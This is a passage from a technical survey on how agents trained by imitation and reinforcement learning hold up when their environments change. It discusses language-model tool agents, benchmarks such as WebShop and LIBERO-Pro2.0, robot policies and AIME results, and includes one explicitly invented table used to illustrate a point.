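A language-model agent can read a description of its tools, so a researcher can change a tool and tell the agent about the change. An Atari network gets no such notice. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, used this to test agents that answer questions about places and do calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either by imitation or with GRPO until it succeeded almost every time in the original environment, then tested it with changes such as these:

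- a tool's name becomes a random code, but its description stays the same;
- a tool keeps its familiar name, but its description now forbids its use;
- a tool that multiplied by 0.5 now multiplies by 0.1, as its description explains;
- a tool returns an error or an empty result, and another tool could do the job.

The first change, like a new colour scheme in a game, leaves the best possible score the same. The second and third require different behaviour, but the agent has the information it needs to adapt.

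Agents from both kinds of training performed worse under such changes. Those trained by imitation tended to rely on memorized names and sequences of steps. Those trained by reinforcement learning were better at using the meaning of a description, but poor at recognising when a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues attribute this weakness to the reward, which was based on correct answers and proper formatting and so did not encourage the agents to learn to refuse. It is a form of the wrong-goal problem that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun.

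*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models before and after reinforcement learning in five environments, including an online shop (WebShop), a simulated household (AlfWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). Training on easy shopping tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so the skill carried over well within one environment. In environments the models had not trained in, scores rose by only about 3.4 points on average.

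These are different environments rather than small variations, so they don't measure model robustness as defined here. They can still reveal habits an agent acquired in training. The table shows the results after training in BabyAI alone.

| Model | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, after | 28.4 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 86.6 |
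| 7 billion parameters, before | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, after | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Xi and colleagues say the larger model collapsed in WebShop because it had learned to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the smaller model had the same training, and its WebShop score nearly doubled while it lost most of its score in AlfWorld. The explanation may be right for the larger model, but it doesn't predict which environments a model will do worse in. Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts per task, which reduces only the noise from testing.

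### Robot policies trained by imitation

The largest recent robustness tests of vision-language-action policies mostly cover policies trained by imitation, and they show how fragile this usual starting point for reinforcement learning refinement is. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a pretrained policy, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity and 33% under the strongest image blur. These figures partly reflect how far each test went, because no common scale relates a change in gravity to a blurred image. Comparing two image changes is more informative. Brightening altered the images about seven times as much as blurring did but barely reduced performance, probably because the edges that the robot needs to place a battery stayed visible.

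*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark built on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. It responds to the observation that policies with high LIBERO scores made the same grasping movement after the object was removed, and followed nearly the same path when the instruction was meaningless. It tests 17 policies, most of them trained by imitation, on eight tasks, with 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. The table gives success rates for five of the policies.

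| Policy | Original tasks | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| RIPT-VLA (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 87.9% | 54.8% | 60.1% |

All 17 policies lost at least 16 points under both kinds of change, and their original scores were poor predictors of their scores after the changes. FastWAM beat π0.5 on the original tasks but did worse than π0.5 after either kind of change. One change to how the robot executes its movements left 15 policies with a success rate of 5% or less. The task was still possible, since LingBot-VA succeeded 87% of the time.

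Rewording the instruction barely lowered most policies' success rates. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, still succeeded about 95% of the time. A policy that ignores its instructions would also be unaffected, so this result isn't good evidence that a policy understands language.

Training a policy in difficult conditions doesn't always stop them from hurting its performance. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language-action policies by imitation on 16,000 demonstrations, half of them in cluttered scenes. Clutter still lowered the policies' success rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, with π0.5 falling from 70% to 61%. Some of this drop comes from the task being harder, because Li and colleagues placed the obstacles in the robot's path. They also count collisions separately from success.

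### Before and after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can raise a policy's score in a changed environment and still make the policy more fragile. These invented results show how:

| | Original environment | After a change | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Result A | 90 | 60 | 67% |
| Result B | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Result C | 90 | 30 | 33% |

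Result A is a more skilled policy that is as fragile as before. Result B is a more fragile policy that is still the better one to use in either environment. In result C, reinforcement learning has damaged an ability the model already had, much as training on BabyAI damaged the larger model's ability to shop.

Most before-and-after evidence from robots resembles A or B, in that scores rise after a change. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports tests of a 9-billion-parameter model that plans a robot's actions. The tests changed lighting, camera position, object layout and four other features, none of which had varied in this way during training. The model originally succeeded in 19.2% of cases, compared with 66.7% after supervised training and 72.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved success rates under all seven changes, with gains ranging from 2.2 percentage points for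 object layout to 7.0 for lighting.

The average doesn't show how many individual results changed. After reinforcement learning, the planner succeeded in 1,547 cases it had failed after supervised training, and failed in 999 cases where it had previously succeeded. By these figures, reinforcement learning fixed nearly half of the earlier failures and undid about 15% of the earlier successes. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a robot policy may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Running the supervised version twice on the same cases would show how many changes to expect by chance.

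*VLA-RFT* (2025) also compares an imitation-trained policy with the same policy after reinforcement learning and reports improvement under every type of change tested. It attributes the refined policy's better adaptation to the wider range of movements that policy used. Haarnoja and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the walking robot they trained with SAC.

RIPT-VLA's results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are less encouraging. The closest comparison is OpenVLA-OFT, the kind of imitation-trained policy that RIPT-VLA refines. RIPT-VLA kept 62% of its original success rate when the change came before the task began and 68% when it came during the task, compared with 61% and 67% for OpenVLA-OFT. The two policies were about equally fragile, and RIPT-VLA scored lower throughout. The benchmark used published versions of both, so this is not a controlled test of adding reinforcement learning.

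A new exam of the same kind is a mild test of a language model's robustness. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. LIMR, a refined version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored ten points above its starting model on the 2024 problems but one point below it on the 2025 problems. Another refined version gained seven points in 2024 and almost nothing in 2025. They interpret this as overfitting to familiar tests. The harder 2025 problems could also have limited the gains, but models trained on written solutions improved on both competitions, and Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, gained about 16 points on each.

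Yu and colleagues ran the most realistic test, using real robots. Their method raised the average success rate on four tasks by 33.7 points over the imitation-trained policies. They then tested the refined policies under ten disturbances, with ten attempts each, and the average success rate was 69%. The robot that put orange halves on a juicer succeeded every time with a plastic orange. The egg-flipping robot, which had practised on a rigid model, succeeded in five of ten attempts with a soft real egg. The robot that put banknotes into a wallet succeeded in four of ten attempts with distracting objects on the table, compared with 77.5% at the end of training.

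These were small policies for single tasks rather than broad pretrained models, and each came from one training run. Yu and colleagues don't report scores for the original imitation-trained policies under the same disturbances, so we can't tell from the 69% whether reinforcement learning made the robots more or less robust. Testing those original policies would take another 100 attempts and no further training.
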